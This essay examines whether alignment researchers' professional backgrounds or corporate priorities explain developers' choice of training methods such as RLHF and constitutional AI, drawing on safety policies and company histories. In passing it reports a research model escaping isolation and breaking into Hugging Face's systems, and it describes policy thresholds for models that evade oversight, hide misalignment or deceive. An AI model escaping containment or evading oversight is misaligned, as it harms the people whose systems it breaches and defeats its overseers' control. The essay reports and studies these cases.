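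Company scientists publish less partly because they do more development work, which produces fewer papers. After Sauermann and Stephan adjusted for the kind of research and the scientists' characteristics, the estimated chance of publishing was 92% in universities and 71% in companies. The adjustments hardly changed the gap in patenting, which remained at 14% in universities and 46% in companies. They interpreted this as suggesting that the two sectors share more of a norm about publishing than about patenting. Scientists trained at universities may have brought the publishing norm into companies. But companies also have their own reasons to publish, such as impressing recruits or preventing a competitor from patenting an idea, so a company's papers are not clear evidence of its scientists' influence.

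The survey suggests that scientists largely sort themselves into workplaces that suit them, rather than being changed by their employers. Among company scientists, those who had graduated longer ago were less interested in pay, the opposite of what one would expect if companies had taught them to care about money. The sectors also differed among scientists who had graduated within the previous three years and had had little time to absorb an employer's values. Of these recent graduates, 74% in universities and 60% in companies called independence very important, while 38% in universities and 54% in companies said the same of pay. The evidence is not conclusive, because Sauermann and Stephan observed each person once and could not separate the effect of age from that of generation. University scientists who had graduated longer ago did value independence more, as one would expect if universities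 had taught them to.

Scientists can say they value independence without giving anything up for it, so evidence of an actual sacrifice would be more convincing. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, looked for such a sacrifice in the job offers that postdoctoral biologists received. Comparing pay across scientists can hide it, because the best researchers tend to get both better pay and more scientific freedom. In an invented example, a sought-after biologist is offered $110,000 by a company that allows publishing and $120,000 by one that forbids it. A less sought-after biologist gets similar offers of $70,000 and $80,000. If the first takes the job with publishing and the second takes the one without, an outsider sees the publishing job paying $30,000 more, even though each biologist would have to give up $10,000 for the right to publish.

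Stern compared several job offers made to the same person. He found that offers with more scope for science came with lower wages, even when he excluded academic jobs. This result depended on comparing offers within each person, and Sauermann and Stephan's data illustrate why. They had data on one job per scientist and generally found that better-paid scientists were also more satisfied with their independence. They cited Stern's point when warning against reading too much into this pattern.

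Scientists differ in how much compensation they would want for giving up publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, which is based on a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, some were willing to give it up for nothing. Those who valued publishing mainly because it helped them in the job market wanted less compensation than those who valued it as a way to advance knowledge. This distinction matters for the professional account because both groups publish, but only the second is clearly following a norm. The first might stop publishing as soon as an employer offered a higher salary or another way to build a reputation. Even the second group's preference is about publishing and may not extend to how a company designs its products.

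### Loyalty to a craft in Silicon Valley

AnnaLee Saxenian's research on Silicon Valley is probably the best-known argument that people can change jobs constantly and still share strong norms. In *The Growth of Silicon Valley*, Saxenian wrote that engineers and scientists there became more committed to one another, to the region and to advancing technology than to any single company. They cooperated informally across companies, which helped skills and know-how spread quickly. Saxenian argued elsewhere that scholars miss this when they treat each company as self-contained.

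Saxenian's 1994 book *Regional Advantage* compared Silicon Valley with Route 128, a cluster of technology companies around Boston. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Cultural Difference With Bottom-Line Effects*, technology employment grew from 60,000 to 265,000 in Silicon Valley over two decades but reached only 150,000 along Route 128. In 1990, Silicon Valley had 39 of the country's 100 fastest-growing electronics companies and Route 128 had four. Saxenian attributed much of Silicon Valley's success to its open and collaborative culture.

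California law may explain some of the movement between companies. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* reports that college-educated men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed jobs more often than those in computer clusters outside California. But job changes were about as common in California's other computer clusters, and the state's courts refuse to enforce non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving for a rival. Engineers may have been loyal to their network partly because the law let them move, since people who expect to change employers every few years have good reason to stay on friendly terms with people at other companies.

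An engineer can be committed to advancing technology without being committed to a particular way of doing it. *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* argues that movement is valuable in computing because it shifts talent towards companies with superior innovations. An engineer who leaves one chip company for another because its design is better abandons her old design out of loyalty to her craft. If machine-learning researchers have this kind of identity, we should expect them to drop RLHF as soon as something better appears. The professional account would then be right about their loyalty but wrong about carry-over.

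Some people expect frequent moves to break down shared norms. On this view, someone who changes employer every two years gets used to adapting, and a company that hires from everywhere ends up with no common standard except its own. Sauermann and Stephan mention a related claim, that university and company science are converging as people and ideas pass between them, but consider the evidence limited.

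The two views are compatible if the effect of moving depends on whom people meet afterward. Engineers who moved around Silicon Valley kept running into the same colleagues, who could go on judging their work. A scientist who leaves a university for a company in another field may lose touch with the colleagues who can judge theirs. Machine-learning researchers look more like the engineers, since they read the same papers and go to the same conferences wherever they work. Rapid growth could threaten their norms more than mobility. In an occupation that doubles in size every three years, at least half the members at any time joined within the past three years, and they may not have learned its norms.

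### When background affects adoption

People's professional background seems to affect what an organisation adopts mainly when they can make the decision. College presidents could start a programme, and partners own the law firms they run. The scientists in Sauermann and Stephan's survey had less power. Their preferences about money and independence did not predict whether they patented, possibly because managers usually make that decision. At an AI developer, almost no one has the power to decide except the few people who choose how to train a release.

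The argument about professional identity applies more broadly when researchers founded the company. Sauermann and Stephan suggest that companies that adopt academic norms early may be able to preserve their scientists' autonomy as the companies age. Former OpenAI researchers were among the founders of Anthropic, so their habits could have become the company's routines. Those routines might persist even if the founders left, and an outsider would then see a method used across the company and attribute it to corporate logic.

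Background also seems to matter more in a closed or cohesive occupation, although a licence alone does not produce this effect, as two studies of lawyers show. Lawyers in a drug court, who had to reach agreement with other professions every week, borrowed other people's logics. Associates in an elite London firm could barely mention their own families; they worked among lawyers, and other lawyers decided whether they would make partner. By that comparison, an interpretability team that reports to a well-known researcher and hires through its own contacts should keep its norms better than researchers scattered among product teams. Machine learning as a whole is an open occupation, which people enter from physics, mathematics and software engineering, so any cohesion is more likely within such smaller groups.

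The last condition is that performance is hard to measure. Sauermann and Stephan draw on organisational theory to argue that employers gain from giving staff autonomy when the best approach is uncertain, effort is hard to observe and managers lack the expertise to judge. Their results only partly support this. With both sectors combined, scientists in basic research were more satisfied with their independence than those in applied research, but there was no significant difference within companies.

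The mutual fund case also suggests that clear figures limit the influence of background only if people agree on which figures to use. A fund's returns are easy to measure, but Boston and New York managers still disagreed because trustees did not accept that rapid growth was the right goal.

Developers can measure much of what they want from preference training by showing users answers from two versions of a model and counting which version they prefer. A researcher attached to the losing method will find it hard to argue with the result. Her background would have more influence over what the comparison should reward, such as whether a flattering answer counts as good. Interpretability has no comparable score. A company cannot easily tell how much risk an interpretability team removed from its last model, so it has to rely on the judgement of experts, most of whom are interpretability researchers.

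## What safety policies and technical reports say about alignment methods

Developers write very little about training methods in their safety policies. METR compared twelve of these policies in December 2025 and found nine recurring elements, none of which is a choice of technique. If the policies did tell staff how to train models, researchers' backgrounds would explain little about which techniques they use.

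| Element | What it covers | Policies that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Dangerous abilities that call for stronger protection | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Deployment mitigations | Measures to stop people from using dangerous abilities | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the developer will hold back a model | 9 |
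| Conditions for halting development | When the developer will stop training | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Testing that does not underestimate the model | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | When the developer will test | 9 |
| Accountability | Oversight inside and outside the company | 12 |
| Updating the policy | How the developer will revise it | 12 |

Alignment training fits most naturally under deployment mitigations, which all twelve policies include but describe in widely varying detail. Naver, a South Korean company, promises "appropriate guardrails" without specifying them, while Amazon lists five kinds of measure.

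Amazon is also the only developer to name a form of preference training in the passages that METR reprints. It uses supervised fine-tuning and "learning with human feedback", with data it prepares with experts in each subject. Amazon gives these as examples of current practice, so it could apparently switch to AI feedback without breaking its policy.

Most of the other companies describe the result they want. Magic and Microsoft promise models that refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind mentions "safety post-training", a phrase broad enough to cover RLHF, DPO and constitutional AI. Cohere relies on filters and human review, and NVIDIA plans to restrict customers from retraining its models without safeguards. METR reprints only excerpts, so a company may name a method elsewhere in its policy, though one would expect to find it in these passages.

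xAI sets a numerical target. It will release a model only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. RLHF might achieve this, and so might constitutional AI or a plain instruction not to deceive, which xAI also gives its models. The company tests for flattery too, using a test that Anthropic introduced, and notes that flattery may come from optimising a model directly for human preferences. That is a criticism of preference training, but xAI's response is to measure the flattery, not to restrict the method.

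Google DeepMind's policy contains little about technique even in its discussion of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The policy describes two illustrative warning levels. A model reaches the first when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it will undermine human control. It reaches the second when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's written reasoning. The second level gives Google DeepMind a reason to keep that reasoning readable for as long as it can, but the passage contains no instructions for doing so.

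Developers have a practical reason to leave training methods out of their safety policies. Most of these policies focus on what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and alignment training can hide those abilities from a tester. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic committed to testing models without safety mechanisms such as "harmlessness training". OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. For these tests, it doesn't matter whether the refusals came from RLHF or DPO.

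### The 2026 revisions

Anthropic has rewritten its policy more than once since METR's comparison. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, its ninth version since September 2023. The company now recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its models are safe at each level of capability. It says that it cannot yet specify in detail which mitigations will be needed, and that developers may disagree widely about what good mitigation looks like.

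For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic names a technique, interpretability, and plans to make meaningful use of it in regular assessments of Claude's behaviour. It also plans to search the logs of its own development work for training processes or data that conflict with Claude's constitution. The constitution limits what Anthropic may teach the model, but not which training methods it may use.

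OpenAI has several overlapping documents. Its main safety policy is the *Preparedness Framework*, and in May 2026 it added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet new legal requirements. The newer framework's section on safety mitigations covers classifiers, human review, investigations and expert advice, but no training technique.

According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes four layers of defence: alignment, isolation, systems that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before employees can use a model outside the isolated environment, the model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily OpenAI can monitor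 it. OpenAI considers a model easier to monitor if it writes out an intention to cheat in its reasoning. This gives researchers a reason to preserve readable reasoning, though the tests do not show which training method to use.

The law also leaves the choice of method open. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they assess catastrophic risks and apply mitigations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In the passages that METR quotes, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to use "appropriate" mitigations that can withstand attempts to bypass them. A company could try to meet either standard with RLHF or constitutional AI. Legal requirements are therefore a good explanation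 for OpenAI's newer framework but a poor one for the company's choice of training method.

Somebody has to interpret "appropriate" and "a strong argument", and specialists are the obvious people to do it, so professional norms can influence how these standards are applied. At OpenAI, however, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, only recommends safeguards, and leadership can approve or reject its recommendations. Formal authority therefore follows the corporate logic, though the framework cannot show how often executives overrule the specialists.

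Readers can now infer slightly more about a developer's techniques from its policy than they could in 2025, including that Anthropic uses interpretability and that OpenAI monitors written reasoning. The policies still contain almost nothing about how either company trains its models, which is where professional identity could explain the most about the choice of techniques.

### What developers report about training

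The industry is more open about alignment methods when it describes common practice. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, lists supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and AI-assisted feedback as common methods, and counts both constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment as AI-assisted feedback. It adds that developers typically combine these methods. The list does not commit any company to keep using them.

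The Forum also attributes differences in developers' safety measures to how they release their models, the attackers they expect, technical constraints, resources and the level of risk they will accept. Its list omits researchers' training and previous employers. This is weak evidence against the professional account, because an industry body may have little interest in such explanations.

For individual companies, the most systematic source is Chalkidis. He put the same ten questions to the documents on each of the six model families:

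1. What aims should the model follow?
2. Who decided on them?
3. Which aim takes priority when they conflict?
4. How do people record their judgements of the model's answers?
5. How does the company recruit and prepare these people?
6. How does it choose the requests they see?
7. Does it discard any of the judgements?
8. How many does it collect?
9. How does it use them in training?
10. Does it publish them?

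Developers were mostly open about how people recorded their judgements and how the company used them. They wrote much less about how they recruited and trained those people, chose requests and discarded data, and they rarely explained what should happen when helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness. These gaps make the professional account harder to test, because a shared way of instructing contractors would be better evidence of a common background than a shared published method.

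The second question bears most directly on professional identity, and Chalkidis allowed for three answers: the development team, the company that employs it, or an independent body. He thought development teams most likely chose the aims, but this is an inference. The uniformity of the aims does not help to settle the question, because researchers who had read the same 2021 paper might all choose helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, but so might managers who wanted a useful, inoffensive and accurate product.

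His survey ends in 2025, and the companies' more recent documents contain much more about checking models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to expose bad behaviour. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's system cards report the results of capability and safety evaluations. Readers can therefore learn more than before about how a model behaved in tests, but not who compared its answers or what instructions those people had.

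Anthropic's safety policy now requires it to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), the company argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, its assessment of the current models, and the processes it used to train them. Training methods are therefore part of the safety argument, but Anthropic allows itself to redact sensitive details from these reports and gives its training methods as an example.

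### Policies and methods by date

The table lists the date of each developer's first safety policy and the training methods the developer has reported. Anthropic's date comes from the changelog in its policy, and OpenAI's comes from the entry *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

| Developer | First safety policy | Training methods reported | Where it reported them |
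|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | RLHF and constitutional AI | Two papers, 2022 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | RLHF | InstructGPT paper, March 2022 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | RLHF | Gemini report, December 2023 |
| Meta | February 2025 | RLHF | Llama 2 paper, July 2023 |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Supervised fine-tuning and human feedback | The policy itself |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Training for honesty, by an unnamed method | The policy itself |
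| DeepSeek | December 2026 | Constitutional AI | V3 report, December 2024 |
| Alibaba | None by mid-2026 | DPO | Qwen2 report, 2024 |
| Mistral | None on METR's list | DPO | Mixtral paper, January 2024 |

METR's list of signatories to the Seoul commitments includes Mistral but not Alibaba or DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's December policy did not fulfil a promise made in Seoul. According to Chalkidis, Mistral's later paper on its Magistral model limits alignment to problems with checkable solutions, so it adds nothing about preferences.

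Published safety policies came too late to cause the first adoption of either RLHF or constitutional AI. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, 18 months after OpenAI described its use of RLHF and after Anthropic had released two generations of Claude. Among later adopters, Meta also reported using RLHF about 19 months before it had a policy, and DeepSeek reported using constitutional AI two years before it had one.

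Google DeepMind's case is less clear, because its Gemini report came only five months before its policy, and a company may follow a draft for months before publishing it. Unwritten rules could have guided OpenAI and Anthropic in the same way, but that would not explain why the rules favoured RLHF. Mistral and Alibaba are a useful check, because they adopted preference training and still had no published policy years after the pioneers.

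The timing argument applies only to the first adoption of a technique. OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment about a year after its first policy, so the policy could have influenced that choice. A policy may also affect how much a developer spends on a technique or how widely the developer applies it, even if researchers chose it years before.

OpenAI's actions in August 2026 are good evidence of such an effect. In July, one of its research models had escaped its isolation during a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Early results then suggested that another model, Astra, might reach the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks, which calls for safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two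 weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

OpenAI already required monitoring when it trained or evaluated its stronger models with tools. After deciding on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, it extended this requirement to every use of Astra with tools. In September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers, so a threshold in a safety policy led fairly directly to more spending on monitoring.

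The policy deserves less credit for the changes to training. OpenAI began applying its "core alignment techniques" at more stages, which included improving its reward models and training models to be more honest about their actions. These changes extended methods it already used. The break-in alone might have prompted them, and OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than the existing Preparedness Framework.

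Documentation requirements may eventually influence technique more. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A team that must defend its training run in writing has a reason to prefer methods whose effects it can demonstrate. It may also prefer methods that reviewers already know, which would strengthen the profession's existing habits.

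Anthropic's policy directs resources through a public list of goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap. By April 2026, the company had begun two ambitious research projects to meet one of these goals, though both are security projects (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company does not treat the goals as hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi expects the policy to have some influence on what Anthropic does, but sees flexibility as its fundamental design principle.

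Policies and professional norms are also hard to separate because researchers can write their norms into a policy. METR's evaluators introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it drew on METR's proposal. Suppose that interpretability researchers at Anthropic persuaded their colleagues to include interpretability in the company's plans. The policy and the staff list would then both predict that Anthropic uses it, but the researchers would have got their way through the policy. Showing that this happened would require drafts, minutes or interviews.

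### Behaviour specifications

A safety policy might prohibit a model from helping someone make a nerve agent. Claude's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised in October 2026, also have to cover ordinary decisions, such as whether to give a frank opinion of a bad poem. Most of what a model learns in preference training concerns these ordinary decisions.

Developers can use the text of a specification in training, as they do in constitutional AI. The Frontier Model Forum gives the Model Spec as another example of principles from which an AI system can generate training feedback. A detailed specification is therefore some evidence that a company trains with AI feedback, since it contains principles a model can apply. It is not conclusive evidence, because the company could instead give the document to human contractors as guidelines and use ordinary RLHF.

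The technique may also influence the document. RLHF can work without a public list of principles because contractors can supply unwritten judgements, but Constitutional AI needs a written list before it can start. By adopting Constitutional AI, Anthropic's researchers committed the company to having some kind of constitution, so the document's existence does not explain why they chose the method.

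The contents of a company's specification may be better evidence about professional identity than its existence. If researchers changed employers and the new employer's specification then came to resemble their former employer's, that would suggest they had brought their values with them as well as their methods. But lawyers, policy staff and executives can all edit a specification, and anyone can copy a published one, so we would need the drafting history before treating similar passages in two specifications as evidence about researchers.

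### Reasons that fit either logic

Developers sometimes give reasons for their choices. OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it looks for safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable. The Frontier Model Forum reports that AI-assisted feedback has become more common as a "scalable" alternative to feedback only from people.

Either professional or market logic could produce these statements. A researcher may want a scalable method because people cannot reliably judge a long proof or a large computer program, and because she thinks good alignment work should still function when models surpass their supervisors. A finance director may want the same method because contractors are expensive. An analyst who counts the word "scalable" in a technical report cannot tell which motive led to it, or whether the researcher would have insisted on the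 method if it had cost more.

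## How preference training spread between developers

RLHF in its modern form began in 2017 as a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports training a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. The method suits tasks like the backflip, which most people can judge by eye but hardly anyone could define with a formula.

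The team gave two reasons for the work. The first, from the alignment literature, was that a system can score highly on the goal its designers wrote down without doing what they wanted. The second was that some systems need thousands of hours of practice, and paying people to judge all of it would be prohibitively expensive. With a reward model, the team needed people to judge less than 1% of what the system did.

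Christiano and colleagues credited the basic approach to academic papers from 2012 and 2014, and took their formula for turning comparisons into scores from a statistical model published in 1952. Their contribution was to make the approach work with large neural networks.

### The mathematics

OpenAI used almost the same formula for InstructGPT five years later. According to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the company trained its reward model to minimise the average of this quantity over all pairs of answers:

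loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the request, y⁺ is the answer the labeller preferred, y⁻ is the one she rejected, and r is the reward model's score. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Only this difference matters, as with chess ratings. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31.

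A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one task supplied a lot of data.

OpenAI then adjusted the language model to make the following as large as possible:

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

The symbol π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y|x) is the probability given by the original model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning only. The term with β is a penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 20 times as likely loses 0.3 points. Without a penalty, the model could drift towards strange answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike.

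In the last term, z is ordinary text from the first stage of training. OpenAI added this term because RLHF had made the model worse at some standard language tests, and training on ordinary text recovered most of the lost performance.

OpenAI maximised the whole expression with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues had developed there in 2017. PPO needs one more model, the value model, to estimate how much reward to expect, so that training can reinforce answers that do better than expected.

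### From robots to chatbots

Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, came to it just after finishing a doctorate in learning theory, according to Filan (2021), who interviewed him for a podcast. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he first wrote about the approach in 2015, joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, and considered starting with artificial feedback before his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people.

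Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017, convinced that language models were the most important place to try RLHF. He built a team that finished its first language project in 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Ryan Lowe then led the group that applied the method to products and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, who had worked on the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, took over.

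Christiano expected RLHF to fail on tasks too hard for people to judge. He wanted it mainly as a foundation for more elaborate methods in which AI systems help people with the judging. Those methods also learn from expensive human evaluations, so he thought somebody had to get the simple version working first.

He also recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to, and many alignment researchers, thought training on such evaluations was impractical. The norms of the wider profession therefore cannot explain why OpenAI started using RLHF. If professional identity played a part, it was that of a small group of researchers who worried about advanced AI and wanted to test their ideas on real systems.

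The commercial case became much stronger in March 2022, when OpenAI reported its InstructGPT results. Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The final training runs for the largest version used less than 2% as much computing as the original training of GPT-3.

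Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that developers might not adopt a technique with a high alignment tax, and presented RLHF as a low-tax technique. The models they tested are now far out of date, but the results gave any developer a good reason to copy the method, whatever its own researchers thought about advanced AI.

### RLHF at DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind had known about RLHF from the beginning, since Leike and two of his colleagues there co-wrote the 2017 paper with three others. According to Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026), some DeepMind researchers used the method in 2019 to train characters in virtual worlds. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind at the time and later at OpenAI, recalls that DeepMind's most senior people expected progress to come from new algorithms and virtual environments, and paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models.

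Irving argued to his new colleagues at DeepMind that a system could learn what it needed from language alone, and reproduced one of his OpenAI papers on the subject. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said he had thought it wouldn't work.

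This is one of the clearest cases of carry-over in the history of alignment techniques, because Irving kept his method after changing employer and won over a sceptical boss. The account comes from Ngo and from a book he quotes, Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. Irving also knew that OpenAI had much larger models than it had released, and he told his colleagues they needed to do better. DeepMind may therefore have followed him because it feared falling behind. If so, his professional convictions explain his proposal better than they explain the company's decision to accept it.

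Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and published their first paper on an assistant a year later. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) wrote that human feedback was complex and potentially costly, so they wanted to know when simpler methods would do. They began with a prompt of 14 invented conversations that showed the model how a good assistant behaves, then compared training on good examples with training on preferences. Training on preferences worked much better when answers could be better or worse by degrees, as with summaries, but little better when an answer was simply right or wrong.

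In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF improved performance on almost all the language tests they tried. They also found that the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's drift from its starting point. By that rule, doubling the gain in reward requires four times as much drift.

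### Who left OpenAI in 2020

OpenAI's RLHF specialists did not take the method to Anthropic. None of the seven people on its alignment team at the end of 2020 went there. The InstructGPT paper provides a partial check, listing only two of its 20 authors as having left OpenAI by March 2022. Christiano had gone to the Alignment Research Center, and Amanda Askell had gone to Anthropic from OpenAI's policy team.

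The claim is accurate but narrow. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had managed Christiano and co-authored the 2017 paper. Tom Brown, another co-author, also left OpenAI to help found Anthropic. So did Daniela Amodei, who had overseen safety and policy at OpenAI, and Chris Olah, who had led its interpretability team. Tom Henighan, who joined them, had worked on safety at OpenAI outside the alignment team.

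Anthropic recruited people who had supervised or helped to start RLHF research, not those who had most recently been building it. This counts against the idea that the method spread because specialists took their knowledge of it from OpenAI to Anthropic. Anthropic's staff could learn the details from OpenAI's published papers, and had a working system within about 16 months. The decision to spend a new company's money on the method came from the founders, who already believed in it and had the authority to choose it.

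### The dispute over RLHF's effects

Ngo focuses on what happened after alignment researchers brought RLHF into companies. He argues that they justified the work as a step towards safer advanced AI, but that in practice it made AI more capable and profitable. In his view, their engineering was hard to distinguish from that of someone interested only in capabilities. The more ambitious methods that were supposed to follow mostly never arrived.

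Ngo's main example is ChatGPT. Its developers drew on InstructGPT and on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Schulman had presented WebGPT as alignment work, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. ChatGPT's success then attracted enormous investment to AI. In Ngo's account, companies kept the language of alignment but decided what to build on commercial grounds, which is a hijacked professional logic in the terms Sarkar and Faik use for organisations.

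Christiano defended his work on RLHF in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release. He argued that researchers could not study the deeper failures of RLHF until someone had built it, and that the experience of building it would help them implement later methods. He also thought RLHF mattered little to revenue at that point. Training on good examples worked nearly as well, he wrote, and others would have developed RLHF anyway. He later added a rough guess that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

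Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, disagreed in the comments. He guessed that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of this effect was due to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. After Habryka explained that he was comparing the $10 billion with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion, Christiano was willing to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks.

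Ngo cites labellers' preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model as evidence against Christiano in their disagreement about training on good examples. He says the model it was compared with had been through supervised fine-tuning, but it was plain GPT-3, so the result does not show what RLHF adds to supervised training. In the same paper, labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. That is a substantial advantage, though InstructGPT had also learned from more data. It supports Ngo and Habryka on the value of RLHF, but it cannot show whether the public would have ignored a slightly worse ChatGPT.

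Habryka and Christiano disagreed about whether RLHF would have arrived anyway, a question that matters for professional identity. Habryka pointed out that no lab focused on capabilities had set up RLHF before ChatGPT, excluding Anthropic because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano answered that Schulman's team would have built RLHF or something equally good, since Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, so he was a poor example of someone with purely commercial motives.

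If Christiano is right, alignment researchers' convictions explain why companies had RLHF by 2022 instead of perhaps a year or two later. They explain much more if Habryka is right. Nobody in the dispute suggests that executives ordered the early work against researchers' wishes or that a safety policy called for it.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that studies how to supervise capable models, replied to Ngo's post that he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that Ngo had not weighed the benefits carefully enough. He also argued that alignment research will inevitably make AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. This makes it even harder to infer researchers' motives from the methods they choose.

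### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's next method dealt with a fault in its own chatbot. The company had asked contractors to choose the less harmful of two answers, and they had rewarded evasion. Its model often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and one objectionable question could make it evasive for the rest of the conversation. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the contractors' judgements of harm with an AI model's, in these steps:

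1. They gave about 183,000 requests designed to provoke harmful answers to a model that they had trained only to be helpful.
2. They asked the model to criticise its answer according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, then to rewrite the answer. They repeated this four times.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewritten answers, mixed with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
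4. They had the new model write two answers to each harmful request. A separate model chose between them according to a randomly drawn principle.
5. They trained a reward model on these choices, together with about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness.
6. They used that reward model for reinforcement learning, as in RLHF.

In one example from "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. The model first recommends an app, then criticises its answer for helping to invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advises against the plan and explains why. People still supplied all the judgements of helpfulness, so the method replaced only part of RLHF.

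"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" gave four reasons for developing its method. The researchers wanted to find ways for AI to help supervise AI, to make the model less evasive, to make its principles easier to inspect, and to change its behaviour without collecting new human judgements each time. Collecting fewer judgements would appeal to any company that wanted to save money, and a less evasive chatbot is also a better product.

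The team's decision to keep written criticisms is better evidence of a professional norm. They tested whether the model needed to criticise its answer before rewriting it, and found that skipping this step made little difference for large models. They kept it anyway because it might make the model's reasoning more transparent. If they had considered only computing and performance, they would have had reason to drop it. However, the step took little extra computing, and the team was running an experiment rather than a product.

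"Machine-learning researcher" is also a poor description of some of the people involved. Yuntao Bai and Jared Kaplan, whom the paper lists as its contacts, came from theoretical physics. Askell, who has a doctorate in philosophy, was one of the clearest personal links between the two companies' work on preferences. She developed Anthropic's "helpful, honest, and harmless" framework and co-authored the InstructGPT paper, which borrowed it.

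Askell's influence grew, and she was the main author of the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026. Another philosopher, Joe Carlsmith, wrote substantial parts of it. The original principles had been much more casual. Bai and colleagues described their choice of principles as "fairly ad hoc", and one principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say.

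A defender of the professional account could define the relevant occupation as alignment research, which people enter from several disciplines. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test, because anyone Anthropic hires to work on alignment then counts as a member of the profession. The company's decision to give philosophers authority over training also looks like a choice by its founders, since machine-learning researchers elsewhere had no such custom.

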